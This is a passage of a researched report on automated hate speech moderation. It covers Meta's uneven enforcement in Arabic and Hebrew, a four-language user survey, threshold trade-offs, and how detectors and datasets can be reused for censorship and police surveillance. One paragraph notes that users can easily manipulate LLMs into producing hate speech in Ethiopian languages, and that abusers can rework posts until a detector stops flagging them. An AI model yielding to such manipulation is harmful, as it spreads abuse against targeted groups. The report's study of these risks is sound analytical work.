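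CyberWell's *Shaheed*, from a group that monitors online antisemitism, criticises the opinion for loosening Meta's rules on glorifying violence. The looser rules can miss harmful posts, because some people use the word to praise killers without showing a weapon. Meta had proposed six signs of violence instead of three, and it tested the shorter list on real posts before deciding. According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), the shorter list caught the most potentially harmful content, and in July 2024 the company agreed to adopt the Board's approach in full. Meta hasn't released the test data.

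### What Meta changed

In what it calls its final update, Meta (2025) reports that by June 2025 it had fully carried out 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations and was still working on one. Since November 2024, a new system has sent serious Arabic cases to the reviewers most likely to understand the dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors but gives no measurements. It has also revised the channel through which local organisations report urgent problems.

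Citing limited resources, Meta dropped a proposal to track how common attacks on particular groups are, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts. It also gave lower priority to explaining removals in more detail, though it says it already gives specific reasons in the vast majority of cases. In its reply on *shaheed*, Meta said it would keep checking how accurately its software enforces the policy on dangerous organisations but wouldn't publish the results by language. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the gap between Arabic and Hebrew has narrowed.

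### Users of Tamil, Quechua, Maghrebi Arabic and Swahili

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, studied moderation in four languages. Researchers interviewed users, activists, moderators and company employees, and held focus groups. They also surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries between April 2024 and March 2025. Elswah and colleagues compare the results (the numbers of respondents here follow from their percentages):

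| Language | Respondents | Worried about hate speech | Worried about removal of content | Had content removed or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 147 | 82% | 78% | 58% |
| Quechua | 161 | 77% | 69% | 42% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 111 | 77% | 62% | 41% |
| Swahili | 143 | 76% | 50% | 22% |

The two percentages add up to 160, so at least 60% of the Tamil speakers must have had both worries. People can want platforms to remove more hate and also fear losing their own posts.

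The last column doesn't measure mistakes, because platforms may have been right to remove some of these posts, or may have removed them for reasons unrelated to hate, such as copyright. About two-thirds of the Tamil speakers who had lost content thought the platform wanted to silence their opinions, but they had no way of knowing. Among Swahili speakers, the most common explanation was that they had broken the rules. The low Swahili figure could mean that platforms make fewer mistakes in Swahili or that they moderate less of it. Quechua speakers often post in Spanish as well, so some of their removals probably had nothing to do with Quechua. The respondents also weren't a random sample.

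The interviews are more useful for finding causes. For the Maghrebi Arabic study, Elswah interviewed 14 people, including six moderators, and held five focus groups. Moderators said they had to judge posts from any Arab country, whatever their own dialect, and that this often led to errors. One TikTok moderator reviewed about 170 videos a day, with 20 seconds to a minute for each. TikTok moderators said that only humans reviewed videos from people with hundreds of thousands of followers. The software's mistakes therefore affect ordinary users more.

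Fear of removal also affects posts that nobody has flagged. Focus group members said they hesitated before posting. Some wrote Arabic without its dots, swapped letters for numbers or used a watermelon emoji in place of the Palestinian flag. These tricks are just as useful to people spreading hatred. Companies also retrain their software to recognise them, so users must keep inventing new ones.

### Why one threshold can't fix both errors

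Suppose an Arabic detector gives a score of 0.7 to a prayer containing "Allah Akbar" and 0.2 to a post that uses a local code word to call for an attack on a village. Any threshold low enough to flag the call to attack also flags the prayer. Adjusting the threshold can't fix this, because the detector would still rank the prayer above the call to attack.

Mistaken removals are likely to be common in languages that software handles badly. Shahid and colleagues cite reports that companies removed Tamil news articles as dangerous speech and repeatedly failed to deal with ethnic hatred in Swahili. They also cite Udupa and others, who found that Perspective underestimated toxicity in Swahili and Hindi.

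A missing detector is worse still. Meta had no working hostile speech detector for Hebrew in 2021, so it had no threshold to adjust, and a stricter Arabic filter would not have caught incitement in Hebrew. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, accuses Meta of letting Hebrew incitement to genocide circulate unchecked during the later war while censoring Palestinians. 7amleh is a campaign group, but its accusation fits the pattern BSR found.

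### Possible remedies

Setting a separate threshold for each language helps when scores are consistently too high or too low, as with Perspective's inflated scores for German, but it doesn't correct errors in how posts are ranked. Platforms would also have to choose each threshold by measuring errors on posts labelled by local speakers. The reported 25% setting was a special threshold for one population, and without published error rates nobody can tell whether such a change is a sensible adjustment or discrimination. Even a single threshold for Arabic may be too crude, since the same score can mean different things in Moroccan and Palestinian posts.

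Hiding a post behind a warning screen does less damage than deleting it, because adults can still choose to look. Warning screens suit graphic evidence of war crimes better than incitement, because people who click through can still act on the incitement. Platforms also need to tell people when they have reduced a post's reach. A Moroccan influencer told Elswah that her Instagram stories usually had 20,000 views, but barely 1,000 when she mentioned Palestine. Without a notice, she couldn't tell whether Meta had limited them or her followers had lost interest, and she had no decision to appeal. The Oversight Board objected when Meta restored the hospital video but excluded it from recommendations, because the company had accepted that the post raised awareness of an important event.

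Platforms can limit the harm of automatic decisions by not penalising the accounts affected. Meta did this after October 2023 for videos that its software removed because they matched ones already judged to break the rules. The policy requires few resources and no better detector, so it seems a sensible default wherever accuracy is unknown. Matching can repeat one reviewer's mistake across thousands of posts, so the Oversight Board wants Meta to reassess any item in its matching database if users often win appeals against the removals it causes.

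Appeals in the user's language are probably the most important safeguard, provided a person who understands the dialect reads them. They achieve little when the same kind of software decides them, as the hospital video shows. In more than 300 of Human Rights Watch's cases, users said they couldn't appeal an account restriction. But appeals can't be the only protection, because many people never use them and a post about an air raid is much less useful if it's restored a week later.

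Local reviewers would prevent some of these mistakes and catch hatred that outsiders miss. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns Swahili posts to moderators from the country concerned, whereas TikTok relies mainly on Kenyans, according to KICTANet's *Content Moderation of Kiswahili on Social Media Platforms*. Elswah and colleagues question whether JamiiForums' method would work on a much bigger platform, though they report that its users were largely satisfied. Local moderation can also enforce prejudice. TikTok's rules for one group of Arab countries treated a woman in short sleeves as unacceptable, and local rules can make it harder for people to challenge norms that violate their rights. Local reviewers should therefore interpret the language but apply a published rule that protects minorities. Meta may find this harder as it replaces human review with AI, which some employees say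 already removes too many harmless posts in languages other than English.

Another option is to let readers decide what they see. Uli, a browser tool from the Indian group Tattle, lets people hide abusive language in Indian languages on their own screens. If it hides a reclaimed slur by mistake, only that reader misses the post, and they can change the settings. A woman facing many insults in Tamil could hide every post with even a small chance of being abusive, without silencing anyone else. Such filters are much less effective against incitement, because hiding a threat from its target doesn't hide it from the people who might carry it out.

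## How can the same tools serve censorship, surveillance or abuse?

A government can turn a hate speech detector into a censorship tool by retraining it on different labels. If its hate speech law is broad enough to cover criticism, it can use the detector unchanged. Police can use the detector to find the people who wrote flagged posts, and anyone can use its training data to write abuse. Researchers call such technology dual use because it can harm people as well as protect them.

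Some of these misuses are better documented than others. Police in India already have AI tools that detect hate speech and also track political activity. China is developing software to monitor public opinion in Uyghur and Tibetan, though not specifically to detect hate speech. There seem to be no documented cases of anyone using a hate speech dataset to produce abuse.

### New labels, same method

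Training adjusts a detector until its scores match the labels. For each post, let y be 1 if annotators marked it and 0 if they didn't, and let s be the detector's score. Training usually tries to minimise the average of:

loss = −[y × ln(s) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − s)]

A marked post that scores 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total, and one that scores 0.1 adds 2.30. Nothing in the formula refers to hatred, so two teams could use it with different labels for the same posts:

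| Post | Hateful? | Critical of the government? |
|---|---|---|
| "Those people are cockroaches" | 1 | 0 |
| "The minister stole the money for our road" | 0 | 1 |
| "The market opens at eight" | 0 | 0 |

The same software would learn to flag the post about cockroaches if trained on the hate labels, or the complaint about the minister if trained on the other labels. A censor may not need to label many posts, since Röttger and colleagues got most of their improvement from the first 200. With an LLM, a censor could rewrite the policy instead of labelling posts.

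A government could sometimes use existing hate speech labels to find its critics. Politics is the most common target of hate in *AfriHate*'s Amharic, Kinyarwanda, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya collections. Muhammad and colleagues' examples of hateful tweets include one in Yorùbá that calls everyone in the APC, Nigeria's ruling party, unfortunate. A detector trained on such tweets could find people who insult the party in power.

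*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines dual use in language technology as the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent. This excludes accidents, such as a filter that mistakenly hides a prayer. The definition is hard to apply to state censorship because it concentrates on violence and sets aside "sanction", which roughly means a penalty that people in power consider justified. A government that jails a critic under a hate speech law would call that a sanction. However, the paper's checklist for researchers includes a question about government surveillance.

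### Monitoring a minority language

States already have many ways to search posts in major languages. In a minority language, officials may depend on a handful of people who can read it, and a detector could be their first tool for monitoring posts at scale. The shortage of data that leaves speakers exposed to hate can therefore also give them some privacy.

*The party's AI* (2025), by the Australian security think tank ASPI, reports that the Chinese state is trying to overcome this shortage. The LLMs behind China's online censorship work in Chinese, and commercial models such as DeepSeek handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean poorly. Companies have little reason to improve this performance, because 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans are a small market in a country of 1.4 billion. But in 2023 the education ministry set up a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing,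 which develops LLMs in all four languages and studies how to use them to analyse public opinion.

The laboratory aims to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would collect text, pictures and videos, identify topics and sentiment, and warn officials early. On its website, the laboratory justifies this work partly as a way to stop people from spreading false information to undermine ethnic unity. A team building a hate speech detector might give a similar reason.

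These are not hate detectors. ASPI calls its evidence partial, and most of it concerns research goals and funding rather than systems in use. The laboratory also wants to monitor countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. A researcher at another Beijing institute had worked on monitoring in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, and has suggested Burmese, Hindi and Indonesian for such analysis.

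A lack of data doesn't reliably protect speakers of a low-resource language from censorship. Lu's *I helped build ByteDance's censorship machine* reports the account of a pseudonymous former employee of TikTok's parent company. Moderators of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, repeatedly asked for software that would recognise spoken Uyghur and cut off the livestream, whether or not the speech was hateful. The company decided not to build it, partly because it had too little Uyghur data and partly because it already watched the most popular streams closely. But Uyghur speakers still couldn't stream freely in their own language, because moderators were already telling streamers whose language they didn't understand to switch to Mandarin, and cutting off those who refused, regardless of what they were saying.

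Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an "authoritarian data problem", in which people who fear punishment censor themselves or use coded language, so the state has fewer examples of dissent to train its models on. But a government that accepts false alarms can still use a poor detector, because it can block or investigate anything doubtful.

### Censorship under broad laws

A hate speech law can cover much ordinary political speech. Ethiopia's law against hate speech and disinformation lets the government fine and imprison people for what they post. allAfrica reports that in May 2026 the country was also setting up a national platform against both, involving government bodies, civil society groups, journalists and technical experts. The platform could give early warning of violence or help officials find critics to prosecute. It is unclear whether it will use automated detection.

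Freedom House (2024), an American organisation that monitors political rights, counted at least 22 countries whose laws require or encourage platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured political, social or religious speech. The count combines requirements with much weaker incentives, so we can't tell from it how many governments order automated removal.

A short removal deadline can encourage platforms to automate moderation, even if the rule doesn't refer to automation. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, Freedom House's latest annual survey, reports that in February 2026 India cut the time platforms have to remove content flagged by the authorities from 36 hours to three (Vesteinsson, 2026). The new rules also require labels on AI-generated material, but the deadline applies to all flagged content. Platforms have so little time to decide whether a post is satire or incitement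 that removing it is their safest choice.

Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that Meta restricted 5.44 million pieces of content in India in the first half of 2026, compared with 28,000 in the same months of 2025. The 2026 figure is about 30,000 a day. We can't tell from the total how many pieces were hate speech, how many were copies of the same item, or how much of the increase the new deadline caused.

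In some smaller cases, it is clearer what officials wanted removed. The state government of Kerala, in India, removed 15,627 posts and links that criticised its chief minister and other ministers, according to IANS's *Amid Rahul's democracy jibes at Centre, Cong-led UDF govt quietly removes 15,627* (2026). Delhi police had about 300 posts taken down during protests, describing them as misinformation, according to Waje's *Delhi Police gets 300 social media posts taken down* (2026). Hyderabad's cyber crime police filed cases against Meta's Indian company and its head over abusive posts about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, The Week (2026) reports. A day later the state government, run by a rival party, relieved the deputy commissioner for cyber crime of his duties.

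No evidence links a hate detector to any of these three cases. Officials can find many critical posts by searching for a minister's name, and legal power over platforms matters more to them than AI does. A detector would mainly help them find criticism that doesn't name anyone.

### Finding the person behind a post

Police in Nagpur, Maharashtra, launched an AI tool called Garuda Drushti in 2025 to fight hate speech, misinformation and online threats. *Garuda Drushti* (Fartode, 2025) reports that the tool classifies posts by categories that include religious sentiments, political activities and threats to VIPs. The tool can also match faces in public images with suspects' profiles. By June 2025 the police had reviewed 30,108 accounts and flagged 643 posts. The Week's *Maharashtra has access to world's best tech to curb cyber crime* (2025) gives similar figures from the state's chief minister,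 but he described the 30,000 as posts and said that 650 had been removed.

Garuda Drushti detects hate, but it also has a category for political activities, which a tool meant only to find hate wouldn't need. It is therefore partly a tool for political monitoring, though there seems to be no public evidence that Nagpur police have used it against peaceful critics.

Hyderabad's police launched a similar system, SOCEYE, in 2026. The Siasat Daily's *Hyderabad police launches AI tool ‘SOCEYE’ to tackle harmful online content* reports that a pilot found 85 hateful or "communally sensitive" posts about one local incident and 126 about another. The police said this led to takedowns and the "identification of troublemakers". Telangana Today (2026) describes a broader purpose that includes surveillance of trending issues that might disrupt public order. Those issues could easily include a planned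 protest. The same force has also bought software that gauges public sentiment, according to Tech Observer, and that purpose is even less related to hate speech.

Police can keep a file on someone long after a post is deleted. In Telangana, the state that includes Hyderabad, police keep "history sheets" on suspected habitual offenders, including some people with no convictions. The South First reports that police had opened 69 of these files on alleged cybercriminals by September 2025, and that Indian law can treat social media offences as organised crime. There is no evidence that SOCEYE's alerts feed into these files, but police could use them that way.

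Even a rare error affects many people if police scan everything they write. Suppose a tool wrongly flags one harmless post in 1,000, and someone writes 1,000 harmless posts in a year. If the errors are independent, the chance that it flags this person at least once is:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

In practice errors cluster, so the detector would far more often flag people who write in a dialect it misreads. Those people might be the minority it was meant to protect.

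A Croatian hate speech detector launched in August 2026 goes further. It scans public posts for extremist messages and automatically reports hate speech to the state attorney, according to Monitor.hr's *Lansiran AI sustav za automatsku prijavu govora mržnje DORH-u*. If it is no more precise than the detectors that Tonneau and colleagues tested on ordinary tweets, most of the reports prosecutors receive will be false alarms unless someone checks them first.

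India is considering a national centre that would use AI to monitor radicalisation, with counter-radicalisation cells in every state, according to an internal note obtained by Singh (2026, *Govt to use AI to monitor radicalisation*). The term "radicalisation" in this proposal could cover even more speech than "hate" does.

Speakers are easier to identify where accounts are tied to real names. China has required real-name registration since at least 2012. In April 2026 Turkey's parliament passed a bill that would check social media users' ages through a government identity system. The bill, which still awaited final approval a month later, would effectively tie every account to a real name. Vesteinsson notes that people in Turkey often go to prison for what they post. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* warned that online anonymity was entering "a period of crisis" as both democracies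 and autocracies adopted identity checks. These laws are separate from hate speech detection, but a police force with both could link a flagged post to a name in minutes.

Identifying the author of a post can be legitimate. If Ethiopian police had quickly found the people urging others to act against Meareg Amare, they might have saved his life. Whether police use the same tool to protect people or to intimidate them depends mainly on the law. Police should have to show a court that a post probably amounts to a narrowly defined crime before they learn who wrote it, and they should delete records of people whom the software flagged by mistake. These safeguards are often weakest in countries where hate speech is most dangerous.

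### Using datasets and word lists to write abuse

A hate speech dataset contains thousands of real attacks, and its word lists include slurs that outsiders might not know. Someone could copy this material or use it to train a model to write more. *AI models for detecting and generating hate speech* (Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro, 2026) examines LLMs in Amharic, Afaan Oromo and Tigrigna and reports that users can easily manipulate them into producing hate speech.

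This shows what the models can do, not that anyone has misused a dataset. It also suggests that withholding datasets would prevent little abuse, because an LLM can produce abusive text without them. Native speakers already know the slurs, so a word list would be most useful to outsiders, such as a foreign propaganda team trying to provoke conflict in a language it barely knows. People who want to spread hate can also run their posts through a detector and adjust them until it no longer flags them.

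People may also abuse the moderation system. Ethiopian content creators allege that people can pay to have an account mass-reported or even suspended, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Nobody has verified these claims. If they are true, platforms' poor handling of Amharic and Oromo probably makes the problem worse, because software that classifies posts poorly is less likely to detect a false report.

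### Protecting voters

Code for Africa's *Ethiopia Election Monitoring Dashboard*, a development version of a tool from a civic technology organisation, uses hate detection to watch for threats to an election. It combines a list of 1,313 terms in Amharic, English and Oromo with a fine-tuned version of AfroXLMR, an openly available model that Muhammad and colleagues also used. The list produced 5,455 matches in 5,000 posts, including these:

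| Term | Matches | Severity on the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| amhara | 1,366 | medium |
| tplf | 1,238 | high |
| war | 901 | high |
| oromo | 252 | medium |
| massacre | 95 | critical |
| tigrayan | 48 | medium |

Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayan are names of ethnic groups, and the TPLF is the party that ruled Tigray before the war. "Amhara" and "tplf" account for almost half of all matches. A post mourning the victims of a massacre would match at the highest severity. The list therefore measures what people are talking about more than how much they hate one another. The tool depends on the AfroXLMR model, which is supposed to take context into account.

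Election observers could use a sudden rise in these matches to decide where to send mediators, but a security service could use the same matches to find people who discuss the TPLF. There seems to be no published evidence that the dashboard has made voters safer or that anyone has misused it.

### Should researchers publish their data and models?

Publishing a dataset lets other people build on it. Muhammad and colleagues reused an existing hate speech dataset for Nigerian Pidgin and three earlier collections for Swahili. Belay and colleagues then used the *AfriHate* labels to test whether extra unlabelled text improves detectors. Without the published data, each team would have had to collect and label far more posts.

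Openness also makes it easier for outsiders to check detectors. *From Detection to Counterspeech* tests three classifiers on 838 hand-labelled Ethiopian posts. If only companies and governments had detectors for Amharic, researchers would need their permission to run such a test, and the public would have to trust whatever results they chose to release.

Restricting access mostly hinders misuse by people with few resources. China's laboratory is building its own models and shares data with six regional universities. Nagpur's police own the rights to Garuda Drushti, which came out of a coding competition and cost very little, according to the chief minister. Keeping *AfriHate* private would have stopped neither project, but it would have shut out students and local rights groups.

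The best argument for restricting publication is that a public dataset, such as one in Tigrinya, could save a repressive government with little money or expertise much of the work of labelling posts. This matters most where a state persecutes the speakers of a language. A public Uyghur detector would be useful to the Chinese authorities, and Uyghurs in China would have no say in how the authorities used it. The benefits of publication seem greater for Swahili or Yorùbá, which have many speakers in countries where universities and rights groups can use the data openly.

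Kaffee and colleagues surveyed language technology researchers about such risks in 2022. Of those who answered, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% often or always thought about it, and 31.8% took no steps to prevent misuse. 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support. But only 48 people completed the survey, and people already worried about misuse were probably more likely to do so. Three respondents were in Asia and one was in Africa, so we know very little about what researchers in the countries most affected think.

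Some respondents limited access to their work, but Kaffee and colleagues note that this can also keep out people with legitimate purposes. They also cite Marchant and Pope, who argue for banning misuse instead of research, because research bans are hard to enforce across borders and nobody can reliably predict which findings will prove harmful. A ban on misuse could work against a company or a criminal, but a government that wants to monitor its critics is unlikely to outlaw that monitoring.

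### Do conditions on release bind anyone?

Muhammad and colleagues say nobody should use models built on *AfriHate* to remove posts automatically. They intend the models for users, moderators, experts and researchers who understand the models' limits, and they want native or near-native speakers involved in any system that uses them. But the tweets, labels and word lists are on GitHub, a public site for sharing code and data. The recommendations are only requests, and someone who downloads the files may never read the paper.

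Such statements can still have some influence, because a company's lawyers may be reluctant to approve a use that a dataset's creators have explicitly rejected, and journalists can embarrass the company if it goes ahead. The *AfriHate* rules guard against wrongful removal better than against surveillance. A Hausa-speaking police officer who checked every flag before opening a file would satisfy the requirement for human review. Police are not on the list of intended users, but they could claim to be experts.

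The owner of a dataset can use a licence to forbid police or commercial use, and can sue anyone who breaks the terms. This gives some protection against companies, and large ones will probably comply because they have assets to lose. But the owner has to discover the breach, and it's usually hard to tell from a finished detector which posts it was trained on. A licence gives very little protection against governments, because a university team might have to sue the state that funds it, in that state's own courts.

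Gated access requires people to apply and explain their plans before downloading the data. The owner can turn away a police force and keep a record of who has a copy. These controls fail if a recipient passes the files on, or if a government orders a local university to hand them over. Staff must also assess applications, often long after the project's grant has ended. Reviewers may trust a professor in London more readily than a volunteer in Dakar, who may need the data more.

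Technical restrictions are another possibility. Kaffee and colleagues mention work by Henderson and others on language models that resist retraining for particular harmful tasks. Building this resistance into hate detectors would be difficult because the permitted and forbidden tasks are so similar. A model that can learn to recognise insults against an ethnic group can probably learn to recognise insults against a president.

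Kaffee and colleagues propose a checklist of eight questions. The questions include whether governments or companies could use the work for surveillance and whether an ethics board has reviewed it for dual use. A conference could refuse papers that leave the questions unanswered, but that would not bind people who later use the work. Nearly every team building a detector would also have to answer yes to the surveillance question. The checklist may be most useful if it makes a team reconsider what to publish.

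Withholding material that could be misused is more reliable than asking people not to misuse it. A team could exclude insults against parties and officials from its hate label, publish the labelled posts but share the word lists only on request, or withhold a trained model. A government could still add its own political labels, but it would have to find and pay people to make them. These choices also have drawbacks. In Ethiopia, an accusation of supporting a party can be an ethnic attack, as it was for Meareg Amare, and a detector trained without such posts would probably miss similar ones.
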